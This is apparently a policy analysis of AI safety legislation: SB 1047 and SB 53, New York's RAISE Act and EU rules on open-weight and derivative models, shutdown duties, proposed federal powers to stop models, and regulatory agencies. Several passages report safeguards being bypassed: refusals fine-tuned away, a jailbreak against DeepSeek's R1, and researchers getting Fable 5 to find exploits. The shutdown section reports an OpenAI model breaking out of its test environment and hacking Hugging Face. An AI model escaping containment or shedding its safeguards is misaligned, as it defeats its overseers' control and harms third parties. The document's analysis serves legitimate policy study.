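Training computation is still useful for deciding which companies to watch, but it is a worse guide to which of their models are dangerous. The Assembly committee noted that frontier models are generally those that take the most computation to train, and a company that has trained one probably has the staff and chips to build other dangerous models. The July 2025 version of SB 53 used the threshold only to identify large developers, and then covered all of their foundation models. The September version also used it to decide which models were covered, so every gain in efficiency now lets a large developer release more capable models without a report. This concession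 drew little attention, but it is likely to exempt more dangerous models than the higher revenue test does.

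## Open-weight and derivative models

A size threshold determines which newly trained models a law covers, but not who should be responsible for a model after other people have copied and changed it. A company that sells access to a closed model can strengthen a safeguard for every customer at once or cut off a customer who misuses the model, but a company that publishes its model's weights can't do either.

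Holding the original developer responsible for later versions of a model encourages it to find out before release what others could do with the model, but also discourages it from releasing the model at all. Shifting responsibility to whoever modifies the model puts duties on startups and students who could not afford to test a model for biological weapons risks. SB 1047 divided responsibility according to how much fine-tuning the later developer had done.

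### What SB 1047 counted as a derivative

The final text from the California Legislature recognized four kinds of "covered model derivative":

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone has changed without fine-tuning it, for example by connecting it to new tools
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

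Developers had to take reasonable care before releasing a covered model that neither it nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable catastrophic harm. If fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million, the result was a new covered model rather than a derivative, and whoever fine-tuned it became its developer.

Wiener's earlier drafts set the threshold for further training at 25% of the computation used to train the original model. The June 2024 amendments replaced the percentage with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 30% of the computation used to train a model that only just qualified as covered. The California Assembly's privacy committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much further training, because a few hundred thousand tokens can start to change its behavior. The committee kept the figure anyway and let the proposed state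 office revise it from 2027.

The $10 million test, added in August, would have made no difference at first, although Calvin presented it as protection for the open-source ecosystem. At $2 per chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost about $42 million, so anyone who reached the computation threshold would already have spent far more than $10 million. The test would have protected fine-tuners later, since computing would get cheaper and a state agency could lower the computation threshold but not the dollar figure. Wiener also specified that a company had to do the full amount of fine-tuning itself to be covered, so earlier fine-tuning by others would not count against a startup.

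These changes helped companies that modify open models but not those that publish them. By keeping more modified versions below the threshold, the changes could have left the original developer responsible for more models that others had modified.

The drafters added the words "exceeds ten million dollars" to the definitions of both a derivative and a new covered model, apparently by mistake. Read literally, the bill therefore treated a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million as neither a derivative nor a new covered model. thezvi wrote that the original developer remained responsible for such copies. Wiener almost certainly intended that, but the definition does not provide for it. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech reported that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the bill set that figure as a maximum.

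### A $9 million model and an $11 million model

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a covered model and publishes the weights. A startup fine-tunes the model to find software vulnerabilities and sells access to it. Criminals use the startup's version to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage.

| Startup's spending | Computation | Status of the startup's model | Who has duties under SB 1047? |
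|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million at $2 per chip-hour | 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Unclear because of the drafting mistake; probably a derivative | The first developer |
| $11 million at $2 per chip-hour | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | Derivative | The first developer |
| $11 million at $0.50 per chip-hour | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | New covered model | The startup, for its own model; the first developer, for the original |

In the $9 million case, the startup has no duties under SB 1047, though the victims could still sue it for ordinary negligence. The first developer would be liable under the bill only if the attorney general showed that it broke one of its duties, for example by failing to test what fine-tuning could do to the model, and that this breach caused the damage. It could then owe a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation, plus damages. If it had taken reasonable care, it would owe nothing under the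 bill, regardless of the size of the loss.

At 2024 prices, the startup passes the dollar test if it spends $11 million but is still well below the computation threshold, so the outcome doesn't change. Summaries that mention only the $10 million figure are wrong about this case.

If a chip-hour cost 50 cents, the same $11 million would make the startup a developer. It would need its own safety framework, an independent audit and a yearly statement of compliance, and it would owe fines and damages if its violation led to the attack. The fine could be as low as $1.1 million if a court counted only the cost of the fine-tuning, but the bill did not specify whether it should. The first developer would still bear some responsibility, because its safety framework had to address the possibility that others would use its model to create another covered model. If it ignored that possibility and its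 release materially enabled the attack, the attorney general could sue both companies.

### The open-source case against SB 1047

Opponents of these rules began by arguing that developers cannot foresee what others will do with their models. Li (2024), in an essay for *Fortune*, wrote that a developer cannot predict every possible use. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, added in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that companies which release their code cannot realistically track the changes people make to it. Both points are right, but the bill required developers to look for a few kinds of catastrophe, not to predict every use, and after August the standard was reasonable care.

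Li and Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, then argued that the bill would make the original developer liable when somebody else misused its model. Lofgren's argument appeared in a letter of August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Neither mentioned that the developer would be liable only if it had first broken a duty. A week after Lofgren's letter, Wiener limited the rule to harm that the developer's model had caused or materially enabled. According to Calvin, a developer would not be liable if the attacker could have built an equally dangerous model without the developer's model.

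A better version of the objection does not depend on automatic liability. In *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* (Understanding AI, July 2024), the journalist Timothy B. Lee pointed out that Meta trained its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, but that anyone could fine-tune the refusals away. Meta knew this, so it could hardly call their removal unforeseeable. If the model was dangerous without them, not releasing it might have been the only safe way to comply.

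Lee also doubted that a court would let Meta weigh a model's benefits, such as its use in defending computer systems, against the harm. Negligence law normally allows this comparison, so the August change to a reasonable care standard weakened this worry. But he was probably right that cautious lawyers would advise against a release while the question was open.

Opponents also argued that fewer open releases would hurt people who cannot train large models themselves. Lofgren wrote that small companies have access to advanced models only because bigger companies publish them. Li was most concerned about universities, where students learn by studying open-weight models. Meta had a commercial interest in the same argument. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told Wiener in June that the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and discouraged a key way for startups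 to compete, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which all support open-source AI, shared the bill's goals but also raised concerns in a joint letter that Mozilla published.

The benefits of open models are real, but the bill did not threaten any that existed in 2024. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest Llama model, less than half the bill's threshold. Students and startups could have kept using it and all smaller models. The loss would have come later. Lee described it well, saying that the best models would all be closed and open models would stay permanently below the threshold.

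Finally, Lofgren argued that the danger did not justify the burden. She cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them. The report was good evidence about the models of 2024 but much weaker evidence about the only models the bill covered, those above 10^26 FLOP, which did not yet exist.

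After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo added that the law would be ineffective because a developer in another state could publish a dangerous derivative and Californians could download it. Wiener (2024) had already explained in an August 11 letter to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it trained its models. That answers the objection for Meta or Google, but not for an anonymous hobbyist or a foreign laboratory with no business in the state.

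Andreessen Horowitz made some of the same arguments but misread the bill. A person who made a derivative had no developer duties, because the first developer kept them, yet the firm wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and no covered models existed, but the firm counted three existing models above that figure and concluded that the bill would soon cover many startups. Its complaint about the proposed advisory committee on open-source AI was stronger, because the committee's guidelines could have added to the burdens on open models but could not have reduced the bill's requirements.

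### Why supporters wanted open models covered

Sponsors of SB 1047 first pointed out that the duties to secure a model, report incidents and be able to shut it down covered only derivatives that the developer controlled. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus told Li that this removed her main objection, the "kill switch". The objection about liability remained, because the duty to take reasonable care over derivatives had no such limit. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Wiener defended that duty as a way to make developers reduce risks before release, while they still could.

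In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) answered Li directly. He called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but denied that it was good in all circumstances. His example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse material. The developer's terms of service prohibited this, but nobody could take the model back once it was public. He thought a democratic process, rather than "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident," should decide when the risks of a release outweigh its benefits.

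Bengio's argument relies on the fact that a company that wrongly keeps a model closed can publish it the next year, but one that wrongly publishes it cannot undo the mistake. This justifies more testing before an open release than before a closed one. How much more depends on the danger, and his example is little help in judging that, because the harm was terrible but far short of the mass casualties that SB 1047 addressed.

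Zvi Mowshowitz told Lee that if the bill stopped a release, that was a sign the release should have been stopped. This argument is persuasive if courts can recognize an unreasonable risk, but if they can't, developers may also hold back safe models.

### What developers have learned since

Later research has weakened the claim that a developer cannot know what others will make of its model. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "high" risk level. In biology, it was slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI ran this test voluntarily, although it had opposed SB 1047, which would have required this kind of testing.

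The test can't cover better training methods that attackers may find later, and comparing each model with those already available can justify a series of releases that each add only a little danger.

Developers can also try to make a model's safeguards harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford filtered text about biological threats out of the training data so the models never learned it. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier defenses withstood, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models were small, with 6.9 billion weights, and could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The method also suits biology better than hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

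Many released models have had much weaker protection. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models tested.

Closed models can also be misused. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Because the attackers had to use Anthropic's servers, the company could detect the campaign, ban the accounts and warn the victims. The publisher of an open-weight model could not have done this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, found that open-weight models significantly benefit research and people with fewer resources, but that users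 can run them where nobody is monitoring.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. By then, many of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies, which supports Lofgren and Eshoo's point that one state cannot control the supply. The short lag also means that a dangerous ability in a closed model may soon appear in an open one, leaving little time to prepare defenses.

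American companies may release fewer open-weight models even without a law like SB 1047. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Newsom had vetoed the bill ten months earlier, so liability under it cannot explain the change.

### Open models under SB 53

SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, but an exemption is hardly necessary because it neither bans releases nor creates new liability. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, so the developer must publish the same report as it would for a closed model. A large developer's safety framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, which leaves the company free to publish them.

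Wiener also dropped the concept of a derivative model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the threshold of 10^26 FLOP includes later fine-tuning and modifications. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or plans to use, that much computation itself. The startup in the example therefore has no obligations under SB 53, whether it spends $9 million or $11 million. The first developer must follow its published safety framework or pay up to $1 million per violation. It would owe no damages under SB 53 for the attack on the power grid, but the victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law. Illinois took the same approach.

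This outcome is close to what the open-source critics wanted. The evidence that they caused the August 2024 changes is good, since Calvin named open-source stakeholders among those whose concerns the amendments addressed. The evidence is weaker for SB 53, because Wiener left out the whole system of liability and release bans, and the rules on derivatives would have had little purpose without it.

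Li had a more direct way to influence SB 53 than most critics did. She had ended her essay by offering to work with Wiener, and after the veto Newsom chose her to help lead the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 carried out. According to the California State Senate, the group's task was to develop "workable guardrails" based on evidence. Her appointment makes it plausible that concern for open models shaped the bill, though several of the group's other members and reviewers would have raised the same concern without her.

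### New York's clause on distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the output of a larger one. Unlike fine-tuning, this doesn't require the larger model's weights, so a company can distill a closed model by paying for access and collecting its responses. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek used the responses of its own R1 model to train six much smaller models, and published all six.

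A computation threshold can miss distilled models, which can inherit much of a larger model's ability at a small fraction of the cost. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed five months after the release of DeepSeek's R1 counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from one and the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

The distillation clause would have done little about a company like DeepSeek, whose reported spending on R1 was far below the act's separate $100 million spending threshold for developers. New York would also have had to prove that the teacher model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and the teacher's developer might never have disclosed its training compute. The clause would have been more useful against a large developer that distilled its own frontier model and released the cheaper version without safety tests.

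The act also limited a developer's responsibility for misuse more explicitly than SB 1047 had. Harm caused by another person counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. An open-weight developer could have disputed all three.

Hochul's chapter amendments removed the distillation clause when they matched New York's definitions to California's. This is weak evidence that opposition to the clause succeeded, because copying California's definition would have removed it even if nobody had objected. The removal still has a significant effect, because a large developer can now train a frontier model, distill it into a model below 10^26 FLOP, and publish the smaller model's weights without reporting on that model under any of the three state laws.

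### Europe's exemption and its rule for modifiers

Of these jurisdictions, only the EU wrote an explicit exemption for open models. GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and other open-source organizations asked for lighter rules in July 2023, while the AI Act was under negotiation, and got part of what they wanted. Article 53 exempts providers of open general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the models. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

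The exemption has two limits:

- It does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. The most capable open models therefore have the same duties as closed ones.
- The license must allow people to use, modify and redistribute the model freely, and the weights must be public. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licenses that restrict commercial use or require large companies to get separate permission.

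Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 meets neither condition for the exemption. Training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and its license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The exemption mostly helps smaller developers, whose models few people considered catastrophic risks.

The guidelines also treat a company that modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the model has systemic risk, in which case the company takes on all the duties of a provider of such a model.

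If the startup had fine-tuned that Llama model, the European threshold of a third of the original computation would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That much computation would cost about $18 million at $2 per chip-hour, so neither the $9 million version nor the $11 million version would make the startup a provider. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the European threshold would be 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as the one in SB 1047.

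The European rule has the weakness that the California committee identified in June 2024. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of the computation used to train it, so the people most likely to make an open model dangerous will almost never count as providers under the rule. Once the weights are public, a Commission order to withdraw the model will not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

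## Shutdown requirements and powers to stop a model

The problem of copies that nobody can recall also shaped the fight over SB 1047's shutdown rule, which critics called a "kill switch." Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown." The California Legislature's June 2024 text defined this as stopping any of the following:

- the training of a covered model
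- a covered model
- all derivatives of a covered model that the developer controls

The bill required developers to describe in their safety frameworks when they would carry out a shutdown, but let them choose the conditions.

Much of the work of shutting down a model is ordinary engineering if the model runs only on the developer's own servers. Staff end the training run or stop the servers that answer users' requests. Shutdown is harder if the model has copied its weights to other computers, or if hospitals and power companies depend on it. The version the legislature passed in August 2024 required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

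SB 1047 required developers to have a way to stop a model in place before they began training it. It separately allowed courts to order a full shutdown at the attorney general's request. Critics concentrated on the requirement for developers, although a court order could have harmed a developer far more.

### The claim that the rule would end open releases

The first definition of "full shutdown" was easy to misunderstand. In the June 5 draft, it covered every copy and derivative on any computer, including rented ones, that the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster possessed or controlled. It exempted copies obtained under a license that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated by the parties. This probably meant open licenses, which anyone can accept without asking, but the wording was very obscure.

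The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient." It argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into the models themselves, and that this would impede open releases. Such a requirement would have been nearly impossible to meet, because whoever runs a model's weights also controls the software around them and can remove any switch. The Future of Privacy Forum lists technical infeasibility and the burden on open-source development as the main criticisms of the rule.

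The Assembly's privacy committee responded by rewriting the definition in June. Developers could now put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trained or ran a model, and the definition no longer covered derivatives outside their control. The committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch."

The committee was right about downloads, but the bill did not define "control". The importance of that omission depended on where the model was running.

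The shutdown duty applied in full to a model that was served only by its developer and not openly released. It probably added little burden there, since a company that sells access to a model already has to be able to cut off customers and take servers offline. Anthropic did not ask Wiener to drop the duty in any of its fifteen requests in July 2024.

The shutdown duty did not apply to downloaded copies. A developer that published its weights complied if it could stop its own training runs and its own copies, so the claim that the shutdown rule would end open releases was false after June. The rule therefore also offered no protection against a dangerous copy in someone else's hands. The separate duty of care over derivatives might still have discouraged open releases.

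If a customer downloaded a model and ran it on rented servers, the developer didn't control that copy and had no duty to be able to stop it. But if a cloud company offered the model under a negotiated contract that let the developer withdraw it, a court might have decided that the developer controlled the hosted copy. The June 5 draft had addressed this more directly by covering computers provided by agreement and exempting only non-negotiated licenses. Under the simpler definition, a developer might have given up its right to withdraw a model to avoid the duty, which would have made the model harder to stop.

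### Duties on cloud companies

SB 1047 also required cloud companies to be able to stop a training run. This rule applied to any "computing cluster" with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and very fast connections between its machines. An H100 chip has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second, so the threshold was roughly 100,000 of them. At realistic speeds, a cluster of that size would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations.

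When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to:

- obtain the customer's identity and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- record the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, and when
- keep these records for seven years and give them to the state on request
- be able to shut down any resources being used to train a covered model

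The August version extended the last duty to resources that the customer used to run models. The duty would then have applied to some hosted copies, but only those of customers that used enough computing power to train a covered model. Very few companies running a downloaded model would need that much.

The case for these duties is that a developer may be unable or unwilling to stop its own training run, while the owner of the machines can always cut the power. The state could also have learned from identity checks who was training large models, which a computation threshold can't reveal if developers keep their figures secret. But a cloud company usually can't see what its customers are computing, so it would have had to rely on what they told it and how much capacity they rented. A mistaken shutdown could have destroyed weeks of legitimate work.

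Anthropic's request that Wiener delete the identity checks failed in 2024, and the checks were dropped only in SB 53, after a veto, so there is little evidence that the request caused their removal. CSIS reports that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put obligations only on model developers, while the Illinois law and the Michigan bill extend them only to outside evaluators.

The idea also appeared in a U.S. Senate bill that would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and provided for oversight of frontier models, cloud infrastructure and advanced chips. The bill did not pass before that Congress ended in January 2025.

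### How the shutdown duty disappeared

In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a much weaker clause for SB 53. It would have required large developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The committee emphasized that this was "a disclosure requirement only," unlike the mandate in SB 1047. A developer that could not shut down its model could have complied by disclosing that.

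The final law, SB 53, omits even that clause. It requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the developer will respond to critical safety incidents, but it doesn't require the developer to promise a shutdown.

CSIS found no shutdown duty in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, and linked its absence to feedback from AI companies and others. There is good evidence that opponents influenced the original bill in June 2024, when the committee quoted the Chamber of Commerce's complaint and rewrote the definition in response. The evidence that they influenced the duty's omission from later bills is weaker, because the duty survived the August amendments and passed both houses, and Newsom's veto message did not single it out. Wiener may have left it out of SB 53 because he was writing a transparency law, where a rule about what developers must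 be able to do would not have fit.

According to CSIS, EU legislators never considered mandatory shutdown authority or duties for computing providers, not even the members of the European Parliament who wanted the strictest rules. CSIS is right that they never considered a shutdown duty like SB 1047's, but the AI Act does let the Commission restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which is a form of shutdown power.

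### Federal power to stop a model in 2026

In June 2026 the US government halted access to two models without a law written for that purpose. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

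Anthropic could cut off its users even though no law required it to have that ability, which weakens the case for a shutdown duty on hosted models. Stopping a model that is evading its developer would be harder. The episode more strongly supports a properly defined government power to stop a model. The Institute for Law & AI took no position on whether the decision was wise, but it criticized the government for improvising with legally questionable powers not designed for frontier AI and for giving the company no due process. It called for legislation as soon as possible.

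In July an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. By November members of Congress had put forward at least four proposals for stopping dangerous models:

- In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).
- The same week Jay Obernolte put forward the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a broader bill with a section on emergency orders.
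- In September, Senate negotiators discussed a power to block the release of models judged unsafe. Stan reported that the extent of the power was still under discussion.
- In November, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors were still working on the text.

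| Measure | Who can order a stop | When | Duty to be able to stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | A court, at the attorney general's request | After harm, or when a threat is imminent | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After one of several listed incidents | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | When a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | No |
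| Senate draft | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | Before release | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act outline | The federal government | During a serious and immediate danger | Text not yet published |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill comes closest to reviving SB 1047's shutdown duty. Companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could fine them up to $2 million a day for lacking this capability and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The bill also directs the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

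*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this as a duty on developers, but the bill applies it to any company that operates a system costing more than $100 million in computing power to develop, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A cloud company that earned that much from hosting someone else's model would therefore have the duty, which would settle the case that SB 1047 left unclear. A company that only published weights would probably have no duty, although the department must update the definitions every year and consider how companies make their weights available.

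Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not mention stopping a training run. The department could issue an order only after an incident, such as a loss of control, interference with a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count. OpenAI said its model had attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so the company could have argued that the incident was exempt. The government could have replied that the test ended when the model escaped.

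### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. But the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists no requirement to maintain a shutdown capability.

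This goes further than SB 1047 in one respect. SB 1047 required the attorney general to persuade a judge first, whereas here the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without advance notice if the danger were too imminent to give it. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, but courts could hear only constitutional objections until the secretary issued a final order. A company could therefore lose the use of its model for about six weeks before a court considered whether the evidence justified the order.

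The bill has several protections for developers. Final orders would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. No federal official, including the president, could use any other authority to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage a repeat of the June export controls, though an administration might still be able to use them by giving a different reason.

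By default, an order would cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would not bind a stranger running a downloaded copy or a cloud company independently hosting that copy, so the government would have the same difficulty with open-weight models that limited SB 1047's shutdown duty.

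### Developers and the trigger for an order

At least one leading developer has tried to limit the new powers rather than prevent them. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had given lawmakers a draft bill that would allow government action against advanced models only for imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is consistent with the company's position in 2024, when it accepted enforcement before harm occurred if a catastrophe was imminent. Critics objected that the draft would let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable.

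A high threshold protects companies from orders based on weak evidence or political pressure. It also makes the power harder to use when it would do the most good, because evidence for a new kind of danger is likely to be incomplete until shortly before harm occurs. The Senate draft would avoid part of this problem by having officials act before release, when a delay would not cut off existing customers, but they would then have to judge a model from tests alone.

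California may also return to the subject. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* says that recommendations the state published in November 2026 allow emergency shutdowns. It argues that such powers are of little use unless somebody has decided what evidence triggers them and tested the shutdown procedure. This is a good argument for reviving the duty California dropped, at least for models that companies host themselves.

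## New regulatory agencies

Someone has to decide whether a safety framework is adequate or whether the evidence justifies stopping a model. Lawmakers have disagreed about whether to create a new agency for this work and how much power it should have. An agency can have four kinds of power over developers:

- **Receiving reports.** The agency can read what developers send and pass it on, but cannot tell them what to do.
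- **Issuing guidance.** The agency recommends practices. Developers may ignore them, although a court might later ask why.
- **Writing binding rules.** The agency fills in the details of a law, and a developer that breaks its rules breaks the law.
- **Licensing models.** A developer needs the agency's permission to train or release a model, and the agency can refuse or withdraw it.

| Body | Strongest power over developers | Status |
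|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services, under SB 53 | Receiving reports | In force |
| Federal AI center in the Commerce Department | Guidance and voluntary testing | Operating without a law of its own |
| Frontier Model Division, under SB 1047 in June 2024 | Binding rules on computation thresholds | Removed in August 2024 |
| Government Operations Agency and Board of Frontier Models, under SB 1047 as passed | Binding rules on thresholds and audits | Vetoed |
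| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Binding rules on reporting and publication | Law takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Office | Binding rules on thresholds, made by the Commission | Operating |
| Under Secretary for AI Security, under the FRONTIER Act | Binding rules, including on the content of safety frameworks | Pending |
| Energy Department testing program, under the AI Risk Evaluation Act | Close to licensing | Pending |
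| Oversight body in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023 | Licensing | Never enacted |

### The Frontier Model Division

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 placed the Frontier Model Division in California's Government Operations Agency. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Division would have reviewed developers' compliance certifications every year and advised the attorney general on possible violations. It would also have published anonymized safety reports, described the kinds of AI incidents likely to constitute a state of emergency, and proposed jury instructions for lawsuits under the bill. From 2027, it would have updated the computation thresholds by regulation. Fees on developers, including one for filing a certification, would have covered its costs.

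The committee denied that this was a licensing regime, and correctly noted that no official would have approved models. But from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from an outside, Division-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The Division would therefore have had some indirect control over releases.

The committee's amendments put the Division under a five-member board. The governor would have appointed one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and legislative leaders would have chosen the other two.

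In its July letter, Anthropic asked the legislature to abolish the Division. It reasoned that California would need a standard-setting agency only if the state enforced the standards before harm occurred. Anthropic proposed keeping just one of the Division's powers, under which the Government Operations Agency could raise the computation threshold but not lower it.

Wiener abolished the Division in August but kept more of its powers than Anthropic wanted:

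- The attorney general would receive compliance statements, incident reports, and notice of each new model within 30 days of its release.
- The Government Operations Agency and the Board of Frontier Models would update the thresholds in either direction, write rules for audits and issue guidance.
- Nobody would accredit auditors.

The board grew to nine members, who had to include experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. thezvi pointed out that the board's guidance was not mandatory. He also expected training with 10^26 FLOP to cost less than $100 million by 2027. In that case, the fixed cost test would have made lowering the compute threshold pointless.

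The opposition probably caused the Division's removal, which came three weeks after Anthropic's letter and two weeks after Andreessen Horowitz criticized the Division's discretion. The opponents won only a partial victory, because the state kept the powers to write rules and issue guidance.

### The arguments against a new agency

Anthropic worried about the Division's vague mandate and inexperience. It also worried that the Division might follow a political agenda and that its decisions could hurt startups and independent developers.

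The complaint about vagueness was partly misdirected, because most of the Division's duties were specific. The bill's safety standard, "reasonable assurance," was vague, and someone would have had to interpret it with or without the Division. An agency can publish its interpretation in advance, while the attorney general and the courts would have had to interpret the standard case by case.

The worry about expertise was reasonable, since a state would have had to compete with AI companies for staff. But governments can get expertise if they pay for it. The federal AI center, for example, ran jailbreak tests of DeepSeek's R1 on a small budget. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

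The same center's recent history is the best evidence for the worry about politics. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. It also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and attention.

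This shows how vulnerable a government testing body can be, but the federal center is an imperfect comparison. No law sets out its duties, and it depends on the executive branch for its leadership. SB 1047 would have set the Division's duties by law, funded the Division with fees, and split appointments to its board between the governor and the legislature. Those provisions would have made the Division harder for one politician to control, but they would have done less to limit the influence of the industry, which would have had a seat on the board.

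Anthropic's concern about startups was its weakest, at least on direct costs, because only developers of covered models had to file certifications and the Division couldn't lower the $100 million cost test. The Division's guidance might still have influenced what customers and investors expected of smaller companies, but that is a much lighter burden than a legal duty.

### The arguments for one

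Supporters of a specialist agency can argue that existing bodies lack staff who can understand what developers send them. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave biologists only slight help with a dangerous experiment. To judge that claim, an official has to know whether the test was hard enough, whether the testers tried to get around the model's safeguards, and how much help would be dangerous. A lawyer in the attorney general's office is unlikely to know these things. If nobody in government can tell a good assessment from a bad one, developers have less reason to produce good ones.

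This is a strong argument for hiring specialists, but they can work in an existing department instead of a new agency, which is what New York chose.

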